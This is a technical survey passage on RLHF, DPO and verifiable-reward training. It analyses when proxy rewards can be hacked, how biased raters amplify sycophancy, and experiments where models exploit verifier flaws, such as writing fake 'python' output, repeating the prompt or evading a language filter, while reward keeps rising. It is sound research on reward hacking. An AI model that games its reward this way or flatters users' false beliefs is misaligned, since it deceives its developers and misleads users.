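For many tasks, such as giving advice, no program can check the answer. Developers instead show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these choices and then train the policy on the reward model's scores. Theories of this process usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference in their true rewards:

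$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r^*$ is the true reward. If two responses have the same true reward, raters choose each half the time. If one response's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they choose it 88% of the time.

This premise is powerful because it turns noisy choices into the true reward itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that needs no separate reward model, shows how. DPO gives each response the score $\tau \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, which measures how much more probable training has made it, and adjusts the policy until differences in score predict the raters' choices. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, include the standard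 result that the DPO loss is lowest when the predicted log-odds of each choice equal the actual log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the actual log-odds are $r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')$. The score must therefore equal the true reward plus a constant for each prompt, and so

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\tau}$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO learns the policy that maximizes the true reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Training directly on the true reward with the same KL penalty would produce the same policy.

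The premise can fail because no score fits the raters' choices. Wills and colleagues show that a score exists exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every triangle of responses. For example, if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no score fits, even though the ranking is consistent. A larger model does not help, because the problem lies in the preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two common causes. People's preferences can form cycles when different qualities matter in different comparisons, and different raters want different things. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats the Bradley-Terry model as only a "local approximation to a complex feedback process".

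A score can also fit raters' choices perfectly without being the true reward. Suppose a user asks about the two dice and adds that the answer must surely be 5/11. One response corrects the user and another agrees. The correction's true reward is 1 higher, but raters like agreement and treat it as worth an extra 1.5, so they prefer the agreeing response 62% of the time. If the reference policy agrees with the user half the time and $\tau = 1$, DPO with unbiased raters would cut agreement to 27%, but with these raters it increases agreement to 62%. The triangle test can't detect the bias because it only checks whether the choices fit some score, and the true reward plus a bonus for agreement is itself a score.

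This bias seems to be real. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, find that weak training makes agreement with false beliefs more common if agreeing responses have a higher average learned reward than corrections do. These reward gaps appeared on a substantial fraction of prompts in benchmark datasets and predicted the direction in which behaviour shifted.

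### Why a partly correct reward is hackable

A natural compromise would be a proxy reward that differs from the true reward, but where switching to a policy with higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a pair of rewards unhackable, and calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

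Such proxies hardly exist. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of possible policies contains an open set (a region in which probabilities can shift slightly in any direction), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies contains such a region. The set of policies that come close to the best possible proxy reward also contains one, so ignoring bad policies doesn't help.

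The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted average, with the response probabilities as weights. Suppose designers value a right answer with a valid argument at 1, a right answer with an invalid argument at 0.5, and a wrong answer at 0. The verifier checks only the answer, so it gives 1, 1 and 0. It never ranks two individual responses in the wrong order, although it treats some as equal that are not. But compare these two policies:

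| Policy | Right, valid | Right, invalid | Wrong | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

B gets a higher proxy reward than A but a lower true reward. A right answer with an invalid argument earns full proxy reward, so gaining more of these can outweigh losing right answers with valid arguments.

Restricting the policies to a finite set makes unhackable proxies possible. In the example above, if the model had to give the same response every time, the verifier would never rank two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has a useful unhackable proxy on any finite set of policies, apart from degenerate cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the description of those cases and derives the impossibility result for open sets from a more general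 theory. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability for a set of only two policies, the trained policy and the reference policy. This covers the comparison designers care about most, but not policies between the two or those produced by further training.

The impossibility result proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition may be too strict because it counts harmless reversals, such as a policy with low proxy reward that happens to have high true reward. Still, the result shows that a theorem covering every policy needs a proxy equivalent to the true reward. A theorem with a weaker premise has to limit how far training can go.

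### When the rewards are correlated on the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys because the two go together when people drive normally. But the proxy failed once training moved away from normal driving. The policy learned to maximize average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps never got anywhere.

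Their premise is that proxy and true reward have a correlation $r > 0$ across the reference policy's behaviour. Logical coherence is a premise of this kind, because $\alpha > \beta$ means that the reward and correct reasoning are positively correlated under the current policy. For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, their Theorem 5.1 says

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

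- $\Delta R$ is the gain in average true reward over the reference policy, and $\Delta\tilde R$ is the gain in average proxy reward.
- $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, so the theorem measures both gains in standard deviations.
- $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. If training makes a response $w$ times as probable as before, $\chi^2$ is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the reference policy's responses.
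- $1-r^2$ is the fraction of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not explain.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an unexplained remainder. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that a policy with divergence $\chi^2$ can raise the average of the remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward, and dividing this excess by $r$ gives the corresponding gain in true reward.

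Suppose training raises the proxy by one standard deviation and the correlation is 0.8, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$. If $\chi^2 = 1$, the guaranteed true gain is $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. The guaranteed gain falls to zero when $\chi^2$ reaches about 2.8. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound is $(1 - 1.2)/0.8 = -0.25$, so the theorem no longer rules out harm.

If half of the reference policy's responses are right, a verifier with this correlation could accept half of all responses, with 90% of the accepted ones being right. A policy that gives only accepted responses, in their original proportions, has a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a divergence of 1. The theorem therefore guarantees that at least 75% of its answers are right, and the actual figure is 90%. Another policy might give only false positives, which are 5% of the reference policy's responses. It has the same proxy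 reward but no right answers. The theorem distinguishes it from the good policy by its divergence, which is 19.

The gap between 75% and 90% arises because the published bound is looser than it needs to be. If $g$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the same premises imply a true gain of at least

$$r g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2 - g^2)}$$

This sharper bound follows from splitting the true reward instead of the proxy, and from the fact that the proxy gain accounts for $g^2$ of the divergence. It gives 0.8 standard deviations for the good policy, which is the exact value. But it turns negative at the same point as the published bound, so it changes the size of the guarantee but not the conditions under which one exists.

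Both bounds penalize all movement, including movement unrelated to the reward. If training also changes the model's vocabulary or tone, those changes raise $\chi^2$ without raising the proxy gain. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{\text{KL}} - 1$, so with a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the guarantee is gone by the time the KL divergence reaches 1.33. That is a small divergence for a long response, where slight changes to hundreds of words add up.

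To put the theorem to use, Laidlaw and colleagues train a policy to maximize the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. They tested this in five settings, one of which was preference training of a language model. There a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward:

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| Trained with no penalty | 9.16 |
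| Trained with the usual KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Trained with the chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

These are medians over five runs. The penalty clearly prevented a collapse, but the improvement over the reference policy was small, and the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty. Each penalized result uses the best of several penalty weights, and picking the best one requires knowing the true reward. The "true" reward was also imperfect. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack the larger model too if they trained on it hard enough.

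Laidlaw and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees a rise in true reward only when the right-hand side is above zero. They construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards, but no policy makes the bound positive. In their example for correlations up to 0.5, at least three quarters of the proxy's variance lies between starting situations, which the policy cannot choose. The same can happen with a language model if some questions are easy and others hard. Proxy and true reward will both be high on the easy questions, so the overall correlation may be high even if the proxy doesn't score good responses above bad ones to the same question. A correlation measured within each question would be more informative, especially for GRPO, which compares only responses to the same question.

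### When errors are independent and very large ones are rare

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is an error. In their analysis, whether a KL penalty is enough to make training on $U$ safe depends on whether the error is independent of the true reward and on how quickly very large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, and light-tailed otherwise.

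If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. The reason is easiest to see when the tail is thinner than any exponential, as it is for the normal distribution. With penalty weight $\lambda$, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to

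$$e^{U/\lambda} = e^{V/\lambda}\, e^{X/\lambda}$$

Because $V$ and $X$ are independent under the reference policy, the second factor changes the distribution of errors but not the distribution of true reward. The true reward therefore has the same distribution as it would if the designers had trained on $V$ itself with the same penalty.

This works even when the errors are large. If $V$ and $X$ are normally distributed with standard deviations 1 and 2, the true reward rises by $1/\lambda$ and the error by $4/\lambda$. Four fifths of the increase in measured reward is then error, but the other fifth is real and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) finds similar growth in the error when a system picks the highest-scoring of many responses. If the errors are normally distributed, the error in the chosen response grows without limit as the number of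 responses increases. So growth in the error does not by itself show that the true reward has stopped rising.

With a heavy tail, a policy can get a high average proxy reward from very rare responses with enormous errors. Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that errors above 10,000 occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, gains at least 10 in average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, the gain is the same and the KL divergence is about 0.0003. The KL penalty is then almost zero. The average true reward also barely changes, because a policy this close to the reference policy can't shift the average of a light-tailed quantity by much. The same strategy gains far less when errors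 are normally distributed. Producing an error of six standard deviations once in a thousand responses adds only 0.006 standard deviations to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.013.

As with hackability, the heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the details of training. If the penalty weight is fixed, they think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence both grow, in which case the true reward may grow too. They think failure is likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, a common practice. They also prove that optimization can fail in a cruder form, where one keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward falls back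 to its starting level as the threshold rises.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and 16,000 chatbot responses with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score very highly. A policy that output the best text from this search 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These results are reasonable evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but indirect, because they measured the tail of the score $U$ and not of the error $X$. A better search might also find more extreme text.

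Independence is the weaker part of the premise, and Kwa and colleagues say it probably fails in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that the true reward eventually falls when a policy trains hard against a small reward model. Independent light-tailed errors would rule this out, so if the errors in those reward models were also light-tailed, they must have depended on response quality.

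Even a mild dependence can remove the guarantee. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exactly right except for mediocre responses, those with true reward between −1 and 1. Their errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from lucky errors on mediocre responses, so the true reward can't keep growing. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it works out to 1, because a response near the top of the mediocre range needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given score.)

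Dependence can also reverse the effect of training as training gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues show that agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{U/\lambda}$ is higher for agreeing responses than for corrections. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 1% of agreeing responses score 6 and the rest score 0. Corrections then score far higher on average. If the model initially agrees half the time, training with $\lambda = 2$ lowers agreement to 42%. Stronger training, with $\lambda = 1$, raises it to 65% because the rare high scores now dominate the average of $e^{U/\lambda}$. A designer who tested only the model trained with $\lambda = 2$ would conclude that the reward discourages agreement.

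Neither half of Kwa and colleagues' result covers RLVR with a reward of 0 or 1. Such a reward is bounded, so it can't have a heavy tail. Its errors also can't be independent of correctness unless the verifier never errs, because an error is 0 or −1 on a right answer and 0 or 1 on a wrong one. It is therefore more useful to describe a verifier's errors by which responses it gets wrong and how often than by how large the errors are.

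### Where each premise has to hold

The premises also differ in how much behaviour they cover. Designers can check a correlation on the reference policy before training by grading a sample of its responses. A sample is much less useful for checking a condition on tails, because errors that occur once in a million responses are unlikely to appear in a sample of a few thousand. A verifier has to stay accurate throughout training. The Bradley-Terry premise has to hold for any response the trained model might give, including those no rater has compared.

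| Premise | Theorem | Where it must hold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward equals correctness | Mroueh | Every policy met in training | The probability of a right answer ends above the reference policy's |
| The true reward generates raters' choices | Standard theory of DPO, as in Wills and colleagues | All behaviour | The trained policy makes the best trade-off between true reward and closeness to the reference policy |
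| The proxy never ranks two policies in the wrong order | Skalse and colleagues | All behaviour | A higher proxy reward never means a lower true reward, but on open sets of policies only equivalent or constant rewards qualify |
| Proxy and true reward are correlated | Laidlaw and colleagues | Starting policy | The true gain has a lower bound, which becomes negative if the policy moves too far for the proxy reward it gains |
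| The error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward | Kwa and colleagues | Starting policy, including its rarest responses | The true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed |

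## Verifier errors: random noise and errors a model can learn to trigger

The simplest way to model false positives and false negatives is to suppose that the verifier accepts every right response with the same probability, the true positive rate (TPR), and every wrong response with another fixed probability, the false positive rate (FPR). Such errors are random, because the chance of acceptance depends on nothing about the response except whether it is right. Youden's index is the difference between the two rates:

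$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. A verifier with $J = 0$ accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and one with negative $J$ accepts wrong responses more often than right ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove that when errors are random, GRPO training reduces the share of wrong responses if $J$ is positive, leaves it unchanged if $J$ is zero and increases it if $J$ is negative.

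### The theorem for random errors

Suppose the model answers a question wrongly with probability $p$. The average reward is then

$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

and its standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, the expected advantages are

$$E[A \mid \text{right}] = \frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma} = \frac{pJ}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sigma} = \frac{-(1-p)J}{\sigma}$$

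The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong responses is $J/\sigma$. For example, if half of the responses are wrong and the verifier accepts 90% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones, then $J = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ and right responses have an average advantage of +0.70, compared with +1 under a perfect verifier. The algebra is the same as in Wen and colleagues' theorem, with right answers in place of correct chains of thought.

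To get from advantages to probabilities, take a model with only one right and one wrong response, and let the logit $z$ control the wrong one, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Raising $z$ increases the log-probability of the wrong response at rate $1-p$ and lowers that of the right response at rate $p$. Averaging over what the model samples, with step size $\eta$, gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\Big(p(1-p)\,E[A \mid \text{wrong}] - (1-p)\,p\,E[A \mid \text{right}]\Big) = -\eta\,p(1-p)\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

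Since $p$ changes $p(1-p)$ times as fast as $z$, the equation of motion is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so $J$ alone sets the sign.

Rad and colleagues extend this to questions with many right and many wrong responses. The right-hand side then gains another positive factor, which depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability within each class, so the sign of $J$ still determines the sign of the right-hand side. Wen and colleagues' proof had a gap at this step, because a class of responses can have a positive average advantage and still lose probability. That can't happen here because, with random errors, all responses within each class have the same expected advantage, so a common response can't move its class's probability in the wrong direction.

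### Rate, not fate

If $J$ stays positive, $p$ falls towards zero from any starting point below 1. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", meaning that noise in this case changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

They estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. Their equation implies that the delay grows as wrong responses become rare. If half of the responses are initially wrong and the verifier reverses a quarter of its verdicts at random, reducing the wrong responses to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing them to 1% takes about 4.9 times as long. With a perfect verifier, the rewards in a group become nearly equal as the model improves, so $\sigma$ shrinks and dividing by it magnifies the few differences that remain. Random rejections of right responses keep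 $\sigma$ large, which weakens this effect.

The slogan also holds only without a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty, the pull towards higher reward and the pull back towards the reference policy balance at a point that depends on $J$. In the earlier example with $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, the share of right answers settled at about 68%. Under El Mansouri and colleagues' extension of Mroueh's recursion, it settles at about 41% if the verifier reverses a quarter of its verdicts, and longer training doesn't raise it.

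### The experiments on code

Rad and colleagues tested the theorem by training the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit tests' verdict as correct, then randomly reversed it for individual responses at rates they chose. They used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The table shows how many of 594 other problems the model solved at the first attempt after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. The reference policy solved about 12.8%.

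| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The signs come out as predicted on problems outside the training set, which the theorem doesn't cover. The experiment is a weak test of "rate, not fate" because the runs ended with their scores still far apart. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended.

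The fall at $J = -0.1$ is too large to fit the equation. Change should slow as nearly all responses become wrong, so a signal this weak should take far longer to eliminate almost every right answer than $J = 0.3$ takes to add a few points. Rad and colleagues suggest a likely reason. A deteriorating model may write longer responses, which the training software cuts off and scores as 0, and these extra false negatives would push $J$ further down.

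The two runs at $J = 0.3$ differ by 1.4 points, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more damage than false negatives. They link this to their results on late training, but those results imply the opposite, since wrong responses die out faster in the long run when the verifier makes no false negatives. The start of training, when about 87% of responses were wrong, offers a better explanation. The gap $J/\sigma$ is then about 1.56 if all errors are false negatives and 0.68 if all are false positives, because accepting 70% of so many wrong responses makes the rewards very noisy. In groups of eight, the two gaps are closer together, at about 0.75 and 0.60, but in the same order. The order reverses once more than half of the responses are right. If the equation is a good guide, random false positives do more damage than random false negatives on hard questions, and less on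 easy ones.

### A wrong response that always passes

All of this assumes the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response. Many real verifiers make the same mistake whenever a response has a certain feature, such as a particular word or an answer close to the right one. An error that depends on a feature of the response or the prompt is systematic, and a model can learn to produce the feature.

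Suppose a model's responses to a question fall into three groups:

- 60% are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of them.
- 39% are wrong, and the verifier never accepts them.
- 1% are wrong but have a feature that makes the verifier accept them every time.

The verifier accepts 1 percentage point of the 40% that are wrong, so its false positive rate is 1/40 = 2.5% and $J = 0.9 - 0.025 = 0.875$. This is an excellent verifier by the standards of the code experiment.

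The group with the feature earns 1 on average and the right group earns 0.9, so under the replicator equation the ratio of the first to the second always grows, at a rate of $0.1/\sigma$:

| Point in training | Right | Wrong, no feature | Wrong, with feature | Average reward | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.875 |
| Peak of right responses | 96.8% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 0 |
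| About five times as far into training | 50% | almost none | 50% | 0.95 | −0.1 |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | −0.1 |

The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong.

The independence premise failed, although $J$ was positive at the start and the average error rates were accurate. The false positive rate of 2.5% was an average of 0 for most wrong responses and 1 for a few, and training changed the proportions of the two groups. If the verifier had made random errors at the same average rates, training would have eliminated the wrong responses. This result does not refute the theorem, which covers only verifiers whose errors are random.

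Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to drift during training, and they treat $J$ as giving the direction of learning at each moment. Here, right responses do become more common while $J$ is positive, peak when it reaches zero and decline once it is negative. Under the replicator equation, $J$ gives the direction for every pattern of errors, but under the ordinary gradient this can fail. However, predicting where training ends requires $J$ to stay positive, and no measurement at the start can establish that.

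The false negatives also matter more than they would under random errors. If the verifier accepted every right response, the right group and the group with the feature would grow at the same rate. The ratio between them would stay at 60 to 1, and right responses would end at about 98%. The group with the feature can overtake the right group only because the verifier rejects 10% of right responses.

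The speed of the takeover depends on the replicator equation. The ordinary softmax gradient favours common responses. Under that gradient, if each group were a single response, the one with the feature would first drop below 0.1% and would need hundreds of times as many steps to take over. In a run of realistic length, the model would hardly ever sample it. Whether a model exploits an error should therefore depend partly on how common the feature is when training begins. Gupta and Joshi point out that no analysis like Rad and colleagues' exists yet for exploitable errors, so most of what we know about them comes from experiments.

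### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, chose a task simple enough that they always knew the true reward. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and a variant of GRPO with four responses to each of 64 new questions per step, for 500 steps. Egashira and colleagues started from an exact verifier and planted one type of error at a time. They then tested each trained model on 500 fresh questions:

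| Planted error | Qwen, right answers | OLMo, right answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
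| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo 16.2%. A delayed run lags behind the clean run but ends near it, a plateau levels off well below it, and in a collapse the true reward eventually falls. The results with random errors were much as Rad and colleagues' theorem predicts, although calling OLMo's 80.0% a delay assumes that it would have caught up with the clean run if trained longer.

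When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled. With "Certainly", the models began with the word and usually still did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", they wrote what looked like a program and then made up its output. For the sum above, one such response gave −33.0534 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

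Applied to a single question, the replicator equation predicts that the ratio of right answers to "python" responses stays fixed, because both earn the reward every time. The collapse probably departs from this prediction because the questions share the network's parameters. A habit of writing "python" earns the reward on all of them, whereas a right answer needs different arithmetic each time.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response in English, so its false negative rate began close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language identification program misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though late.

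### Which triggers a model learns

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues introduced the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage response $y$ would have under the exact verifier. A positive value means responses with the trigger are right more often than the model's other responses to the same questions.

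They estimated this quantity for three-word phrases from 9,216 responses by the untrained model. They then trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a verifier that accepted anything containing one particular phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
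| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was initially about as bad a sign, but it was half as common. The model stopped using it and learned the arithmetic. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus even when they were rare, because they spread along with correct reasoning until nearly every response earned the reward.

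The replicator equation also cannot produce the disappearance of "let me verify". The verifier accepted every response with the phrase, so the phrase never had a below-average reward. The softmax gradient's bias toward common responses may explain the disappearance, as in the example with three groups. Shared parameters may also explain it.

These results show why the initial error rate was a poor predictor. The verifier that rejected English had a $J$ close to zero at the start, yet training succeeded. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range accepted by the verifier that allowed approximate answers, so that it accepted wrong answers only on one side of the right one. This verifier made fewer mistakes and no new ones, so its initial $J$ was higher. But training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward consistently pushed the model towards overestimates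 or underestimates.

The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the trigger that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most versions of the verifier that accepted approximate answers, which had only caused plateaus before. It could probably produce nearly right answers from the start and gained little by making them exact.

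A trigger is less dangerous if it works only some of the time. When the verifier accepted "python" responses 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered somewhat after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. This does fit the replicator equation, because the verifier now accepted right answers more often than "python" responses. Using the exact verifier on one step in ten also helped, turning the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the models still kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

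The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the evidence comes from one arithmetic task with planted errors, whereas a verifier in ordinary use may have several flaws that interact.

### Random errors that fit the theorem poorly

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained models on mathematics while reversing the rewards for a random fraction of the questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the benchmark MATH-500, not far below its 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B, a similar-sized model from Meta, fell to 0% with only 30% reversed. At 30%, $J$ averages $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, so the theorem seems to predict slower learning rather than a collapse.

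Part of the explanation may be that these errors are not random in the theorem's sense. When Lv and colleagues reversed a question, they reversed the reward for every response to it, so $J$ was −1 on that question and +1 on the others. Their plots cover 150 steps of 128 questions from a training set of 57,000, so few questions can have come up again with a different verdict. The theorem applies to one question at a time and predicts that the model gets worse on the reversed ones. The overall result depends on how learning carries over between questions, which the theorem does not cover. Lv and colleagues also used PPO, an older algorithm that compares rewards with a second network's predictions rather than with a group average. The second network learns from the same faulty rewards.

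Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's lower tolerance for noise to its weak reasoning. A weak model receives mostly mistaken rewards: if 5% of its answers are right and the verifier reverses 30% of verdicts, about 89% of the rewarded answers are wrong. But Qwen also started at about 5% and coped with more noise, so a low starting score can't be the whole reason.

Qwen may have succeeded despite the reversals because it hardly needed a reward for correctness. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to", whether or not the answer was right. Qwen's score still climbed to 70.2%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. If rewarding stock phrases works nearly as well as rewarding right answers, Qwen's success with 40% reversals is weak evidence that a positive $J$ caused it.

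Wrong entries in an answer key also affect whole questions. If the model sometimes gives the wrong answer listed in the key, the verifier accepts some wrong responses and no right ones, so $J$ is negative on that question. If the model never gives that answer, every response earns 0 and the question has no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls these active and inactive noisy labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case of active noise, in which every label was one of the model's own wrong answers. The average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels, but the model became less accurate.

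Models also differ in how many wrong labels they tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, while Llama deteriorated at 50%. Llama's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing the listed answers. Memorization might also have contributed to Llama's collapse in Lv and colleagues' experiment, though Llama had less opportunity to memorize there because so few questions were repeated.

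El Mansouri and colleagues reversed verdicts for individual responses, as the theorem assumes, and still found large differences between models. With a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.4, Qwen3-4B scored 24.9% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 52.2% after training without noise. Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.6%, compared with 52.8%. At the same $J$ of 0.3, Qwen was the more fragile model this time, losing 27 points while Llama lost almost none. Some loss is expected because these runs had a KL penalty and a fixed length. They also lacked GRPO's usual cap on each update, and Gupta and Joshi note that restoring the cap in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points. None of this explains why the two models differ so much.

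Models can also improve when $J$ is zero. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. One proposed explanation is that the cap on updates amplifies habits the model already has, and another is that the model had seen the benchmark's problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the second explanation on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains, and inverted rewards made performance collapse quickly. These results, on problems the model could not have memorized, were close to the theorem's three cases.

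## Idealization: when a false premise does no harm

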